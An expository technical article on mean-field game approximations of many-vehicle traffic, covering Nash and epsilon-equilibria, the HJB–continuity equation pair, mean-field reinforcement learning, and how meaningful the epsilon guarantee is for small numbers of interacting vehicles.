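# Mean-field game approximations of many-vehicle interaction, and what their epsilon-equilibrium guarantee is worth when few vehicles interact

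## Vehicles as players in a game, and why their number is a problem

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of decision-makers, each pursuing its own interest and responding to the average behaviour of the rest rather than to particular individuals. Mathematicians and control engineers developed the theory in the mid-2000s, and traffic researchers have since applied it to roads full of automated vehicles. In these traffic models, the average is usually the traffic density, the number of vehicles on a given stretch of road. The method is appealing because a model that tracks how each vehicle reacts to every other becomes too hard to solve beyond a handful of vehicles, while a model of one typical vehicle reacting to a density takes the same effort to solve whether it represents a thousand cars or a million.

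The solution is an approximation, but it is guaranteed that when a finite number of vehicles follow the resulting driving strategies, no vehicle can lower its own cost by more than a small amount, epsilon, by driving differently. Epsilon shrinks as the number of vehicles grows.

### Two cars

Two cars travelling close together on a motorway are enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose the first would like to travel at 30 metres per second and the second at 20, and that neither likes a difference in speed, because a difference means that the gap between them is closing or opening. If their speeds are $v_1$ and $v_2$, a simple pair of costs is

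$$J_1 = (v_1 - 30)^2 + (v_1 - v_2)^2, \qquad J_2 = (v_2 - 20)^2 + (v_1 - v_2)^2.$$

A vehicle's cost is a number that adds up everything it tries to avoid. Its strategy is its driving plan, which in this example is a single speed. Its best response is the strategy that minimizes its cost when the other vehicles' strategies are fixed. Minimizing the first car's cost over its own speed gives $v_1 = (30 + v_2)/2$, halfway between its preferred speed and the second car's speed. Doing the same for the second car gives $v_2 = (20 + v_1)/2$.

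If the second car holds 20, the first does best at 25. But once the first is doing 25, the second does best at 22.5, and the first then does best at 26.25. Each adjustment is half the size of the one before, so the speeds settle at about 26.7 and 23.3, where neither car can gain by changing its speed alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per vehicle, in which each is a best response to the rest.

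An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) tested a two-car game on one-tenth-scale model cars approaching a crossing. The cost function penalised missing the desired speed, accelerating, and coming too close to the other car, with the last penalty rising steeply as the predicted distance fell below a safe one. At each step the controller predicted 1.5 seconds ahead, compared the combinations of accelerations available to the two cars, and applied its own part of an equilibrium. When the cars arrived symmetrically, both yielded and then stayed where they were, which avoided a collision but left neither able to cross. An unequal start broke the deadlock. In simulation one car was already rolling at 0.4 metres per second, and on the hardware one car started 1.0 metre from the crossing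 and the other 1.2 metres. An equilibrium guarantees only that no vehicle can gain by changing its own driving, or can gain at most epsilon in an epsilon-equilibrium, and this can be true even when traffic is at a standstill.

### Own cost or shared cost

A game differs from cooperative control, in which all vehicles minimise one shared cost. If the two motorway cars minimised the sum $J_1 + J_2$, they would drive at 26 and 24, and each would have a cost of 20, compared with about 22.2 at the Nash equilibrium. These speeds are not an equilibrium, because the first car's best response to a neighbour driving at 24 is 27, which cuts its own cost from 20 to 18 and raises its neighbour's from 20 to 25.

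Much of the research on controlling automated vehicles assumes a common objective. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the assumption is restrictive when vehicles differ in preferences, priorities or attitudes to risk, which is the normal state of a public road. They also put a limit on what selfishness costs. In their model, if any two vehicles affect each other equally, the equilibrium that their method selects has a total cost at most twice that of full cooperation. (The motorway pair does far better than that, at about 44 against 40.)

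The same distinction applies to large populations, where the two names are easy to confuse. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, uses "mean field game" when each player minimizes their own cost and "mean field control" when players cooperate to minimize a common cost. Epsilon bounds what one vehicle can gain by deviating alone, so it applies to the mean field game.

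### From two cars to N

An N-vehicle game is a game in which N vehicles each choose their driving to minimise their own cost, which depends on what the others do. Huang, Di and colleagues (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Autonomous Vehicles Velocity Control*, write it down for N automated cars on a closed highway with no entrances or exits. Car $i$ has position $x_i(t)$ and speed $v_i(t)$, which must lie between zero and a free-flow maximum. A strategy is now a whole speed profile, from the present moment to the end of a planning horizon $T$, and its cost is

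$$J_i(v_i, v_{-i}) = \int_0^T f_i\big(v_i(t), x_i(t), x_{-i}(t)\big)\,dt + V_T\big(x_i(T)\big),$$

where the subscript $-i$ means "all cars except $i$". The function $f_i$ is the cost of driving at each moment, covering such things as efficiency and safety, and $V_T$ expresses any preference about where the car ends up. A Nash equilibrium is a set of profiles $v_1^*, \dots, v_N^*$ with

$$J_i(v_i^*, v_{-i}^*) \le J_i(v_i, v_{-i}^*)$$

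for every car $i$ and every speed profile $v_i$ that the car could adopt instead.

If the other cars' movements are given, finding the best profile for one car is an optimal control problem, and engineers have good methods for those. But $f_i$ depends on the positions of all the other cars, so the best profile for car $i$ depends on every other car's profile, and each of those depends on car $i$'s. Finding an equilibrium therefore requires solving N coupled optimal control problems at once.

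The standard procedure, which worked for the two motorway cars, is to compute a best response for each vehicle in turn and repeat until nothing changes. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives an example with five vehicles at an intersection. The controller replans every 0.24 seconds, looking ten steps ahead with two components of acceleration per step, so each strategy is a list of twenty numbers. Each sweep requires one optimisation per vehicle, and the controller needed about two and a half sweeps on average each time it replanned, or roughly thirteen optimisations every quarter of a second.

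To keep up, Liu and Liu start each calculation from the previous step's answer and stop after a few iterations. The error stays small while the vehicles are far apart. It grows when they meet in the middle of the intersection, where they interact most strongly, because the game then changes quickly from one step to the next.

With more vehicles the numbers get out of hand. N vehicles form N(N−1)/2 pairs, and every pair is a potential conflict that somebody's cost has to include. If each vehicle has only five accelerations to choose from, the number of joint choices grows much faster still:

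| Vehicles | Pairs | Joint choices, five accelerations each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 10 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 45 | 9,765,625 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ |

A computer can check 4,950 pairwise distances almost instantly, but direct methods fail because they must also search over the vehicles' joint behaviour. Trying every combination, as Kataria and colleagues do, is sensible for two cars but impossible for twenty. Imran, Peters and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with mobile robots in *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation*. Their planner lists the ways each robot could pass the others, on the left or on the right, and then combines the lists. One example with five robots produced 270 joint plans. Because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of robots, they filter the plans before solving any game and limit themselves to groups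 of about three to five.

Better hardware or better solvers would move these limits but probably not remove them. Laurière cites complexity theory results showing that computing a Nash equilibrium is very hard in general. Liu and Liu also note that an equilibrium in which every vehicle follows one definite plan, without randomising, may not exist unless the costs have some special structure. Their own costs have such a structure because the penalty for closeness is the same for both vehicles in a pair.

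### What a vehicle controls

The size of each vehicle's problem also depends on whether the model covers longitudinal control, lateral control or both. Longitudinal control is the choice of speed or acceleration along the lane, as in following another car. Lateral control is the choice of position across the road, including lane changes. The highway game of Huang and colleagues is purely longitudinal, which makes it much simpler. A car that only moves forward plans for the road ahead, so in their model the cars behind do not influence its speed. A car changing lanes must account for the vehicle behind the gap it enters as well as the one in front.

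Within longitudinal control, a model may let the vehicle set its speed directly or only its acceleration. Hu and colleagues give both versions. In the first, the position changes at whatever speed the strategy $\phi_i$ dictates:

$$dx_i = \phi_i(t, x_i)\,dt.$$

In the second, the strategy sets the acceleration, and the speed follows from it, with a random disturbance $\sigma_i\,dW$ added:

$$dx_i = v_i\,dt, \qquad dv_i = \phi_i(t, x_i, v_i)\,dt + \sigma_i\,dW.$$

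If a car controls its speed directly, it can drop from 30 metres per second to 10 instantly in the model. A car that controls its acceleration and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds and 80 metres to do the same, so it can't slow to 10 metres per second before reaching something 50 metres ahead. Controlling acceleration is more realistic, but the model must then track each vehicle's current speed as well as its position. Huang and colleagues have vehicles control speed, and compare this choice to the oldest family of traffic-flow models, in which the density at a point determines the speed of the cars there. They leave acceleration to later work.

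### Responding to the crowd

In the mean-field approach, as Huang and colleagues describe it, each car reacts to a "mass", the combined effect of all the other cars, rather than to each of them individually. On a road, this mass is a density that varies with place and time. For 100 cars, the approach replaces 4,950 pairwise interactions with 100 relations between a car and the density. If the cars are alike, these relations are identical, so solving one is enough.

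Laurière names two assumptions behind this step. Homogeneity means that all players have the same form of dynamics and costs. Anonymity means that a player's cost depends on how the others are distributed, not on which of them is where. The game then reduces to a single optimal control problem for a typical car and an equation for how the density of cars moves. The density that the typical car assumes when it plans must match the density that results when every car follows that plan.

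The idea has two origins. One is *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007), which named the idea by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the effects of very many particles on one another with an average field. The paper considers a very large number of rational players with limited information, each choosing a strategy based on the overall state of affairs, and its examples come from economics and finance.

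Three control engineers, Minyi Huang (not the Huang of the highway model), Malhamé and Caines, independently reached much the same construction by another route (Li, Zhang and Zhao, 2016, *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games*). They had been working since at least 2003 on how large numbers of wireless devices should set their transmission power. In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2006), they called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle and listed road traffic among its applications, citing a 1952 paper on traffic theory by J. G. Wardrop. They wrote that the method is for systems in which any other single individual has a negligible influence on an agent, but the population as a whole has a significant one.

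### Many vehicles, few neighbours

A long stretch of motorway may well meet that condition as a whole, but it is much less clear that a single driver's situation does. At any moment a driver deals with perhaps half a dozen vehicles: the one in front, the one behind, and those alongside in the next lanes. If the car in front brakes hard, the effect on the driver behind is the same whether the road holds twenty cars or twenty thousand.

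Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model on this basis. Under weak interaction, each vehicle's effect on another is of order 1/N and vanishes as N grows, whereas under strong local interaction a near neighbour's effect stays the same size however many vehicles there are. They place collision avoidance in the second kind, outside classical mean-field theory. Huang and colleagues, however, present their mean-field controller as a method for car-following, which is a highly local interaction.

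Both positions are defensible, because a road can hold thousands of vehicles while each responds to only four or five others. The mean-field approximation is justified by the large total. The remaining questions are how much its guarantee is worth to a vehicle whose costs depend on only four or five others, and how many vehicles must interact before epsilon is small enough for the guarantee to be useful.

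## Replacing pairwise interactions with a traffic density

Both questions depend on what the approximation leaves out. Huang and colleagues derive theirs in steps small enough to show where each piece of information is lost. They start with N cars whose costs depend on one another's positions, and end with equations that contain only a density, a speed and a cost at each point of the road. They then convert the solution into a speed plan for every car.

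### From positions to a density

In the N-car game, the running cost of car $i$, $f_i(v_i, x_i, x_{-i})$, depends on the car's speed, its position and the positions of all the other cars. With 100 cars, this cost is a function of 101 numbers. Three assumptions reduce it to a function of two numbers.

The first is anonymity, so the cost can depend on where there are cars but not on which car is where. The empirical distribution, the actual spread of the N cars along the road at one moment, contains everything that is left:

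$$\rho^N(x,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\delta\big(x - x_j(t)\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a spike of zero width and total weight one, and the sum puts one spike at each car.

A function that is zero almost everywhere and infinite at each car is awkward to use in a cost. Huang and colleagues therefore spread each car over a smoothing window, the stretch of road from a distance $\sigma$ behind it to a distance $\sigma$ ahead:

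$$\rho^N_\sigma(x,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\xi_\sigma\big(x - x_j(t)\big), \qquad \xi_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\xi\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\xi$ is a smooth bump with an area of one. Statisticians call this a kernel density estimate, and *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it beside histograms as a common way to estimate a mean field from a finite number of agents. (Because of the factor 1/N, the result is a share of all the cars per metre. Multiplying by N gives cars per metre, which is easier to picture, and the examples below use that.)

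The remaining assumptions are that all cars have the same form of cost, $f$, and that this cost depends on the density only at the car's own position. Car $i$'s total cost then becomes

$$J_i = \int_0^T f\big(v_i(t),\, \rho^N_\sigma(x_i(t),t)\big)\,dt + V_T\big(x_i(T)\big),$$

and the running cost is a function of only a speed and a density.

*Computational investigations of a multi-class traffic flow model*, by Machtalay, Habbal and colleagues, relaxes the assumption of identical cars by extending the model to cars and trucks. Each class has its own density and its own cost function, which may depend on both densities, so the number of equations only doubles.

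Restricting $f$ to the density at the car's own position removes more information. $f$ could also depend on the density along the whole road, or on whether it is rising or falling ahead, but Huang and colleagues leave such costs to later work. In their model, if the bump is symmetric, a neighbour 20 metres ahead adds as much to a car's density as a neighbour 20 metres behind. Huang and colleagues argue that the cars behind still have no influence, because a car moves only forward, into traffic already ahead of it. That is true in the limit, but only approximately true for a window of finite width, which includes the car itself and whatever is just behind it.

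### Letting the number of cars grow

Huang and colleagues then let N go to infinity while keeping L/N fixed, where L is the length of the road, so the average spacing between cars stays the same. They also let $\sigma/L$ go to zero, so the window becomes a vanishing part of the road and a car experiences only the density at its own position. In this limit they replace $\rho^N_\sigma$, which depends on N individual positions, with a smooth density $\rho(x,t)$, called the mean field, which no single car can affect.

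The window has to be narrow compared with the road but wide enough to average over many cars. Suppose 100 cars share 2,000 metres of road, an average spacing of 20 metres. A window with $\sigma = 100$ metres is 200 metres long and contains about ten cars. With $\sigma = 10$ metres it contains about one, and the density jumps whenever a car enters or leaves. If the road grows to 200 kilometres with 10,000 cars and $\sigma$ stays at 100 metres, $\sigma/L$ falls to 0.0005, as the limit requires, but the window still contains about ten cars. So $\sigma$ must also grow relative to the spacing between cars. Huang and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 5 per cent of the road length in their simulations, which meets this condition, but the window then never shrinks relative to the road.

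This trade-off is difficult on a real road. At a spacing of 20 metres, a window containing 100 cars is two kilometres long and extends far beyond the few vehicles a driver interacts with.

### The two equations

With a smooth density in place of the other cars, a generic car chooses a speed $v(t)$ between zero and the free-flow maximum $u_{\max}$ to minimise

$$J(v) = \int_0^T f\big(v(t), \rho(x(t),t)\big)\,dt + V_T\big(x(T)\big).$$

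The car needs to know the density along the whole road, now and for the rest of the planning horizon. Huang and colleagues assume that the car observes the current state of the road and anticipates what the other cars will do.

Instead of solving this problem separately for every possible starting point, they define a value function $V(x,t)$, the lowest cost that a car at position $x$ and time $t$ can achieve between then and $T$. Suppose the car drives at speed $\alpha$ for a short time $\Delta t$ and optimally after that. It pays $f(\alpha,\rho)\Delta t$ now, and the rest of its trip costs $V(x+\alpha\Delta t,\, t+\Delta t)$. The best choice of $\alpha$ minimises the total:

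$$V(x,t) = \min_{0\le\alpha\le u_{\max}}\Big\{ f(\alpha,\rho)\,\Delta t + V(x+\alpha\Delta t,\; t+\Delta t)\Big\}.$$

For a small $\Delta t$, the last term is approximately $V + \alpha\,\Delta t\,V_x + \Delta t\,V_t$, where the subscripts mean rates of change with position and time. Subtracting $V$ from both sides and dividing by $\Delta t$ leaves

$$V_t + \min_{0\le\alpha\le u_{\max}}\big\{ f(\alpha,\rho) + \alpha V_x \big\} = 0.$$

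This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, and the speed that achieves the minimum is the optimal speed $u(x,t)$. The derivative $V_x$ measures how much worse the rest of the trip becomes per metre the car moves forward. A positive $V_x$, caused for example by a jam ahead, favours a lower speed.

$f$ must be strictly convex in speed for the optimal speed to be unique, so its slope must rise with speed. Huang and colleagues justify this by diminishing returns, arguing that each extra metre per second is worth a little less to the car than the one before.

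The second equation describes how the density changes when every car drives at $u$. Cars don't appear or disappear on a closed road, so the number on any stretch changes only by the difference between what flows in and what flows out. The flow is density times speed, which gives the continuity equation

$$\rho_t + (\rho u)_x = 0.$$

Suppose a 100-metre stretch of road has 0.05 cars per metre moving at 20 metres per second at its start, and 0.06 cars per metre moving at 15 metres per second at its end. Flow is density times speed, so one car enters per second and 0.9 leave, and the stretch gains a car every ten seconds. Ordinary traffic-flow models use the same equation, in which the number of cars on a stretch changes at the rate of inflow minus outflow.

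The two equations must be solved together, because the optimal speed depends on the density at all later times, and the density at later times depends on the speed. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation runs backward in time from $T$, the only time at which the value function is known, with $V(x,T) = V_T(x)$, while the continuity equation runs forward from time zero, the only time at which the density is known. A mean-field equilibrium is a speed field and a density that satisfy both equations at once.

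### What a car pays for

Everything about a car's preferences is in the function $f$, and Huang and colleagues try two versions. One is

$$f_{\text{sep}}(u,\rho) = \frac12\left(\frac{u}{u_{\max}}\right)^2 - \frac{u}{u_{\max}} + \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{jam}}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{jam}}$ is the density at which traffic stands still. The squared term stands for kinetic energy and makes high speeds expensive. The term with the minus sign rewards speed, because a faster car covers more ground. The density term is a penalty for being in heavy traffic, which is how the model represents safety. Mathematicians call this cost separable because speed and density appear in separate terms.

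The other version keeps the energy and efficiency terms and multiplies the safety term by the speed:

$$f_{\text{non}}(u,\rho) = \frac12\left(\frac{u}{u_{\max}}\right)^2 - \frac{u}{u_{\max}} + \frac{u\,\rho}{u_{\max}\,\rho_{\text{jam}}}.$$

This version penalizes a car for driving fast in heavy traffic and gives no penalty to a car standing still in a jam. Neither version includes the distance to the car in front.

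The optimal speed comes from minimising $f + uV_x$ over $u$. For the non-separable cost the result is

$$u = u_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{jam}}} - u_{\max}V_x\right),$$

and for the separable cost it is the same without the density term, $u = u_{\max}(1 - u_{\max}V_x)$. In both cases the model cuts off any speed below zero or above $u_{\max}$.

Suppose the free-flow speed is 30 metres per second, the jam density is 150 cars per kilometre and the current density is 60, so that $\rho/\rho_{\text{jam}} = 0.4$. A car that does not look ahead has $V_x = 0$. Suppose also that as a car approaches a jam, the cost of the rest of its trip rises by one unit every 150 metres, so that $u_{\max}V_x = 30/150 = 0.2$, and that as a car leaves a jam, this cost falls at the same rate.

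| At 60 cars per kilometre | $u_{\max}V_x$ | Speed, non-separable cost | Speed, separable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anticipation | 0 | 18 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Approaching a jam | 0.2 | 12 m/s | 24 m/s |
| Leaving a jam | −0.2 | 24 m/s | 30 m/s (the limit) |

With the non-separable cost, a car's speed at a given density ranges from 12 to 24 metres per second, depending on what lies ahead. With the separable cost and no anticipation, the car drives at 30 metres per second at any density, even in a standing queue. The density penalty is the same at every speed, so a car can reduce it only by planning to be somewhere else later. The separable cost is easier to analyse, but it makes sense for driving only if the planning horizon is long enough for a car to act on the penalty.

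### The older model inside the new one

The non-separable speed without anticipation, $u = u_{\max}(1 - \rho/\rho_{\text{jam}})$, is the Greenshields relation from traffic engineering, in which speed falls linearly from $u_{\max}$ on an empty road to zero at the jam density. Combined with the continuity equation, it gives a standard version of the 1950s Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model, in which the speed of traffic at any point is a fixed function $U(\rho)$ of the density there.

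Huang and colleagues prove that the mean-field game reduces to this model as the planning horizon shrinks to zero. If the cars have no preference about where they end up, $V_T$ is constant and $V_x$ is zero at time $T$. If $V_x$ also changes at a rate of at most $M$, its magnitude at time zero is at most $MT$. The anticipation term therefore goes to zero with $T$, and the car chooses the speed with the lowest cost at that moment. The proof assumes that the game has exactly one solution for all short horizons, and that it is smooth.

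We can also get the older model without shortening the horizon. If the cost is $\tfrac12(U(\rho)-u)^2$, a car that always drives at $U(\rho)$ has zero cost and can't do better by looking ahead, so the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards solution is an equilibrium at any horizon. Huang and colleagues do not prove that it is the only one. Traffic that fits the older model could therefore come from short-sighted cars with one cost or far-sighted cars with another, so we can't infer what drivers are minimising from the traffic pattern alone.

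Anticipation makes a large difference in their simulations. Each simulation started with a jam at 95 per cent of the maximum density on an otherwise nearly empty ring road and ran for three time units, each long enough for a car at full speed to go round once. In the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model, the jam formed a shock wave, a sharp jump in density, which weakened but lasted to the end. In the mean-field game, the density became even around the road after about one time unit with the non-separable cost and about two with the separable cost. Cars in the game slowed down well before reaching the jam and sped up as soon as they left it. In the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model, cars approaching a jam travel at the same speed as cars leaving it wherever the density is the same.

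With units chosen so that $u_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\text{jam}}$ are both one, and leaving aside the speed limits, the non-separable game reduces to

$$u_t + u\,u_x = -\rho_t.$$

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a car as it moves along the road, so a car brakes where the density is rising and accelerates where it is falling, at a rate equal to the density's rate of change. This resembles a car-following rule, but it depends on the density rather than on any individual car ahead.

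### Solving the pair

The most direct method is fixed-point iteration. One guesses the density for the whole period, solves backward for the speed, uses that speed to solve forward for a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. This is the procedure that worked for the two motorway cars, with the density replacing the other car. The adjustments shrank steadily for the two cars, but nothing guarantees that they will for a density. According to Huang and colleagues, the iterations converge only for short planning horizons, with no theory establishing how short. This is a serious limitation because a very short horizon leads back to the Lighthill-Whitham-Richards model.

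Variational methods avoid the problem when the cost is separable and no speed limits bind. The game is then a potential game, in which a single function tracks what every car gains or loses by changing its driving. Solving the two equations amounts to minimising one overall quantity subject to the continuity equation, which standard optimisation software can do for any horizon. The method does not apply to the non-separable cost, which is more plausible for driving.

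Huang and colleagues use Newton's method, which works in principle for any horizon and either cost function. They divide the road into 120 cells and the period into 480 time steps, then solve for the density, speed and value in every cell at every time step together, which gives about 173,000 unknowns. Newton's method starts from a guess, replaces the equations with linear approximations around it, solves those, and repeats from the new point. It may never converge from a poor guess, so they first solve the game on a coarse grid, where it is easy, and use each solution as the starting guess for a finer grid. To solve the linear equations in each Newton step faster, they use an approximate version that ignores the coupling between the forward and backward parts. The estimated error fell roughly in proportion to the grid spacing.

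Machtalay and colleagues applied the same approach to problems with as many as 88 million unknowns on high-performance computers. They warn that Newton's method takes a lot of computation and may fail when the solution is not smooth or when the cars' motion contains no randomness, as is the case here. They therefore add a small artificial viscosity, a term that smooths out sharp jumps. They also note that the solution may not be unique. The usual proof of uniqueness needs a condition from Lasry and Lions, roughly that crowding makes a place less attractive, which does not always hold in these traffic models. Huang and colleagues leave both existence and uniqueness open for the general form of the game, although the separable version has a unique solution. If there are several equilibria, the one a solver finds could depend on where it starts.

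### Back to individual cars

The solution is a speed field $u^*(x,t)$, a recommended speed for each place and time. To turn it into N individual plans, Huang and colleagues let each car drive at the recommended speed wherever it happens to be:

$$\hat v_i(t) = u^*\big(x_i(t),t\big), \qquad \dot x_i(t) = \hat v_i(t), \qquad x_i(0) = x_{i,0}.$$

Each car starts from its initial position and follows the field step by step, which produces its whole speed profile. The number of cars hardly matters at this stage, because each extra car requires only one more run through the field. In one example, 21 cars that began in a cluster ended up evenly spaced around the ring. Huang and colleagues separately use simulation to test how close such plans come to an equilibrium of the original N-car game.

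Cars that drive in this way never pass one another, provided the field is smooth enough that only one path goes through each place at a given time. If two cars were ever at the same place at the same time, the field would give them the same speed, so they would move together from then on. The same reasoning works backward in time, so they must always have been together. Two cars that start at different places therefore can't meet.

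This is a weaker safety property than it sounds. The model treats cars as points, and two paths that never cross can still come within a metre of each other. Machtalay and colleagues state that their version, which uses the same construction, does not account for collisions. The plans also come from a density computed in advance. If the car in front brakes unexpectedly, the field $u^*$ and the speed it gives the car behind stay the same until someone solves the game again with the new positions.

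### Averaging actions instead of positions

A different method, also called "mean field", averages the neighbours' actions instead of the vehicles' positions. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, without a model of their surroundings. Each agent learns a function $Q$ that estimates the total reward following an action in a given situation. $Q$ depends on every agent's action, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it did for the vehicles choosing among five accelerations.

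Yang and colleagues reduce this in two steps. First they write the value to agent $i$ as an average over its $n$ neighbours, taken one at a time:

$$Q(s, a_i, a_1, \dots, a_n) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} Q(s, a_i, a_k),$$

where $s$ is the situation and $a_k$ is neighbour $k$'s action. Then they write each neighbour's action as the mean action $\bar a$ plus a deviation $\delta_k$, and expand $Q$ around the mean with Taylor's theorem:

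$$Q(s,a_i,a_k) = Q(s,a_i,\bar a) + \nabla Q\cdot\delta_k + \tfrac12\,\delta_k\cdot\nabla^2 Q\,\cdot\delta_k.$$

The middle term averages to zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Yang and colleagues drop the last term, which leaves $Q(s,a_i,\bar a)$. The agent responds to one imaginary neighbour who performs the mean action.

Replacing neighbours' individual actions with their mean discards the variation among them. Suppose a driver's penalty equals the square of a neighbour's braking, and one of four neighbours brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the others hold their speed. The average of the four penalties is 16/4, or 4. The mean braking is 1 metre per second squared, which gives a penalty of 1. The difference of 3 is the variance of the neighbours' braking, so the approximation is worst when one neighbour acts very differently from the rest.

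Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the size of the last term for each neighbour. The bound depends on how sharply $Q$ curves and is the same for any number of neighbours. They argue that the terms tend to cancel out when the agents are alike, but in the braking example the terms are all positive, so they don't cancel.

This loss is avoidable when there is a finite set of actions. Yang and colleagues represent each action as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the choice, so the mean action is the share of neighbours choosing each option. A function that is linear in these lists can reproduce any table of pairwise values, and the dropped term is zero for a linear function.

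The first step, which treats the neighbours one at a time, is harder to repair. *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) demonstrates the problem with four workers in a model organisation. Each can act for itself, act for the group or balance the two, and part of the reward depends on what all four do together. The best plans found using only pairwise rewards earned a total of 12, while the true optimum earns 13. A driver looking at a gap in the next lane faces a similar problem, because whether the gap is usable depends jointly on the cars ahead of and behind it. The paper's alternative is to record how many agents take each action, which loses nothing as long as it doesn't matter who does what.

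Averaging also loses information by giving every vehicle equal weight. *Hierarchical Mean-Field Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Multiagent Systems* makes this objection using the example of predators whose importance to one another changes with their distance from the prey. On a road, the car directly in front usually matters more than one two lanes away. *Multi-type* versions of the method, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes, keep a separate mean for each kind of agent, such as allies and enemies. This would separate cars from trucks, but it would still give two identical cars the same weight wherever they were.

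Despite these losses, the method did well in the original experiments. In one task, which Yang and colleagues compare to traffic controllers each sending between zero and nine vehicles onto a main road, the agents had to bring the total close to a target. With 100 agents, every method tested succeeded. With 500 and 1,000, only the two mean-field methods learned to do it. The target in this task is a total, which a mean preserves. Yang and colleagues also proved that the learning converges to a Nash equilibrium, but only under what they call a strong assumption about every intermediate game.

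Agents choose their actions using the mean action from the previous step, which can delay their responses to one another, according to *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025). Later versions predict the mean instead. Another problem is that there is no complete set of actions to average if some agents do not act at a given step. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026, by a different Yang) gives traffic networks as an example, and replaces the mean action with the share of agents in each observed state, which is defined whether or not anyone acts. If the state is a vehicle's position on a road divided into cells, these shares form a histogram of traffic density.

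## What an epsilon-equilibrium promises

A speed plan taken from the mean-field solution is a best response to a smooth density. On the road, each of the N cars faces the other N−1 cars instead, so its plan is probably a little worse than the best it could do, and epsilon is an upper bound on the difference.

### The definition

Let $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_N$ be strategies for the N-vehicle game. They form an epsilon-equilibrium if

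$$J_i(\hat v_i, \hat v_{-i}) \le J_i(v_i, \hat v_{-i}) + \varepsilon$$

for every vehicle $i$ and every strategy $v_i$ that it may use instead. The left-hand side is vehicle $i$'s cost when everyone follows the plan, and the first term on the right is its cost when it alone switches to $v_i$. So no vehicle can save more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own driving. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the strategies are a Nash equilibrium. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, give the same definition for rewards, which players maximise. According to Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, the economist Radner introduced the idea with oligopolies in mind, since it may be unrealistic to expect firms to find exact best responses.

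A vehicle's exploitability is the cost it would save by switching to its best response:

$$e_i = J_i(\hat v_i, \hat v_{-i}) - \min_{v_i} J_i(v_i, \hat v_{-i}).$$

The smallest valid epsilon is the largest of these savings. It is easy to work out for the two motorway cars, which would like to drive at 30 and 20 metres per second:

| Speeds (m/s) | Cost to each car | Cost after a best response | Smallest epsilon |
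|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 20 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 26 and 24 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 26.7 and 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 |

Any set of strategies is an epsilon-equilibrium if epsilon is large enough, so the term means little without epsilon's value. A smaller epsilon also doesn't mean lower costs, as the last two rows show.

### Small compared with what?

Epsilon has the same units as the cost, so multiplying every cost by 1,000 also multiplies epsilon by 1,000 without changing how anyone drives. An epsilon of 2 is a tenth of the cost for the cars driving at 26 and 24, but it would be negligible if each car's cost were 20,000. A natural remedy is therefore to divide epsilon by the vehicle's cost, which gives a relative epsilon.

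Dividing epsilon by the planned cost makes sense only if the zero point of the cost scale isn't arbitrary. With the non-separable cost function of Huang and colleagues, costs are often negative. In the earlier example of traffic at 60 cars per kilometre, a car driving at its optimal speed of 18 metres per second has a running cost of −0.18, while a stationary car has a cost of zero. Adding 0.18 to every running cost would change nobody's driving, but it would make the planned cost zero and the relative epsilon infinite. It is safer to compare epsilon with the difference in cost between the plan and a clearly bad alternative. If the alternative is standing still, an epsilon of 0.01 per unit of time is about 6 per cent of that difference.

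Even an epsilon that small allows quite different driving, because the cost is nearly flat around its minimum. In evenly spread traffic, driving at speed $u$ instead of 18 metres per second adds only $\tfrac12\big((u-18)/30\big)^2$ to the running cost, where 30 is the free-flow speed. If every car drove at 22, each could save 0.009 per unit of time by slowing to 18, so traffic at either speed satisfies an epsilon of 0.01.

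### A limit and a number

Guo and Laurière prove that, for any epsilon above zero, there is a number $N'$ such that the mean-field strategy is an epsilon-equilibrium in every game with at least $N'$ players. They assume that the other players affect a player's reward but not how that player moves, and that the reward changes continuously with the distribution of the others. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, prove a similar theorem that also allows the population to affect how a player moves.

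Neither theorem gives a value for $N'$. It could be 40 or 40 million, so the theorems don't establish whether the guarantee applies to 50 vehicles.

A rate of convergence is more useful. *Linear-quadratic mean field games with Volterra dynamics* (2026), which covers systems whose past affects their present motion, has a bound of the form

$$\varepsilon_N \le \frac{c}{\sqrt N},$$

where $c$ does not depend on N. Four times as many players halve the bound. But with 100 players the bound is 0.04 if $c$ is 0.4, and 4 if $c$ is 40, so a rate becomes a usable guarantee only when someone has worked out the constant.

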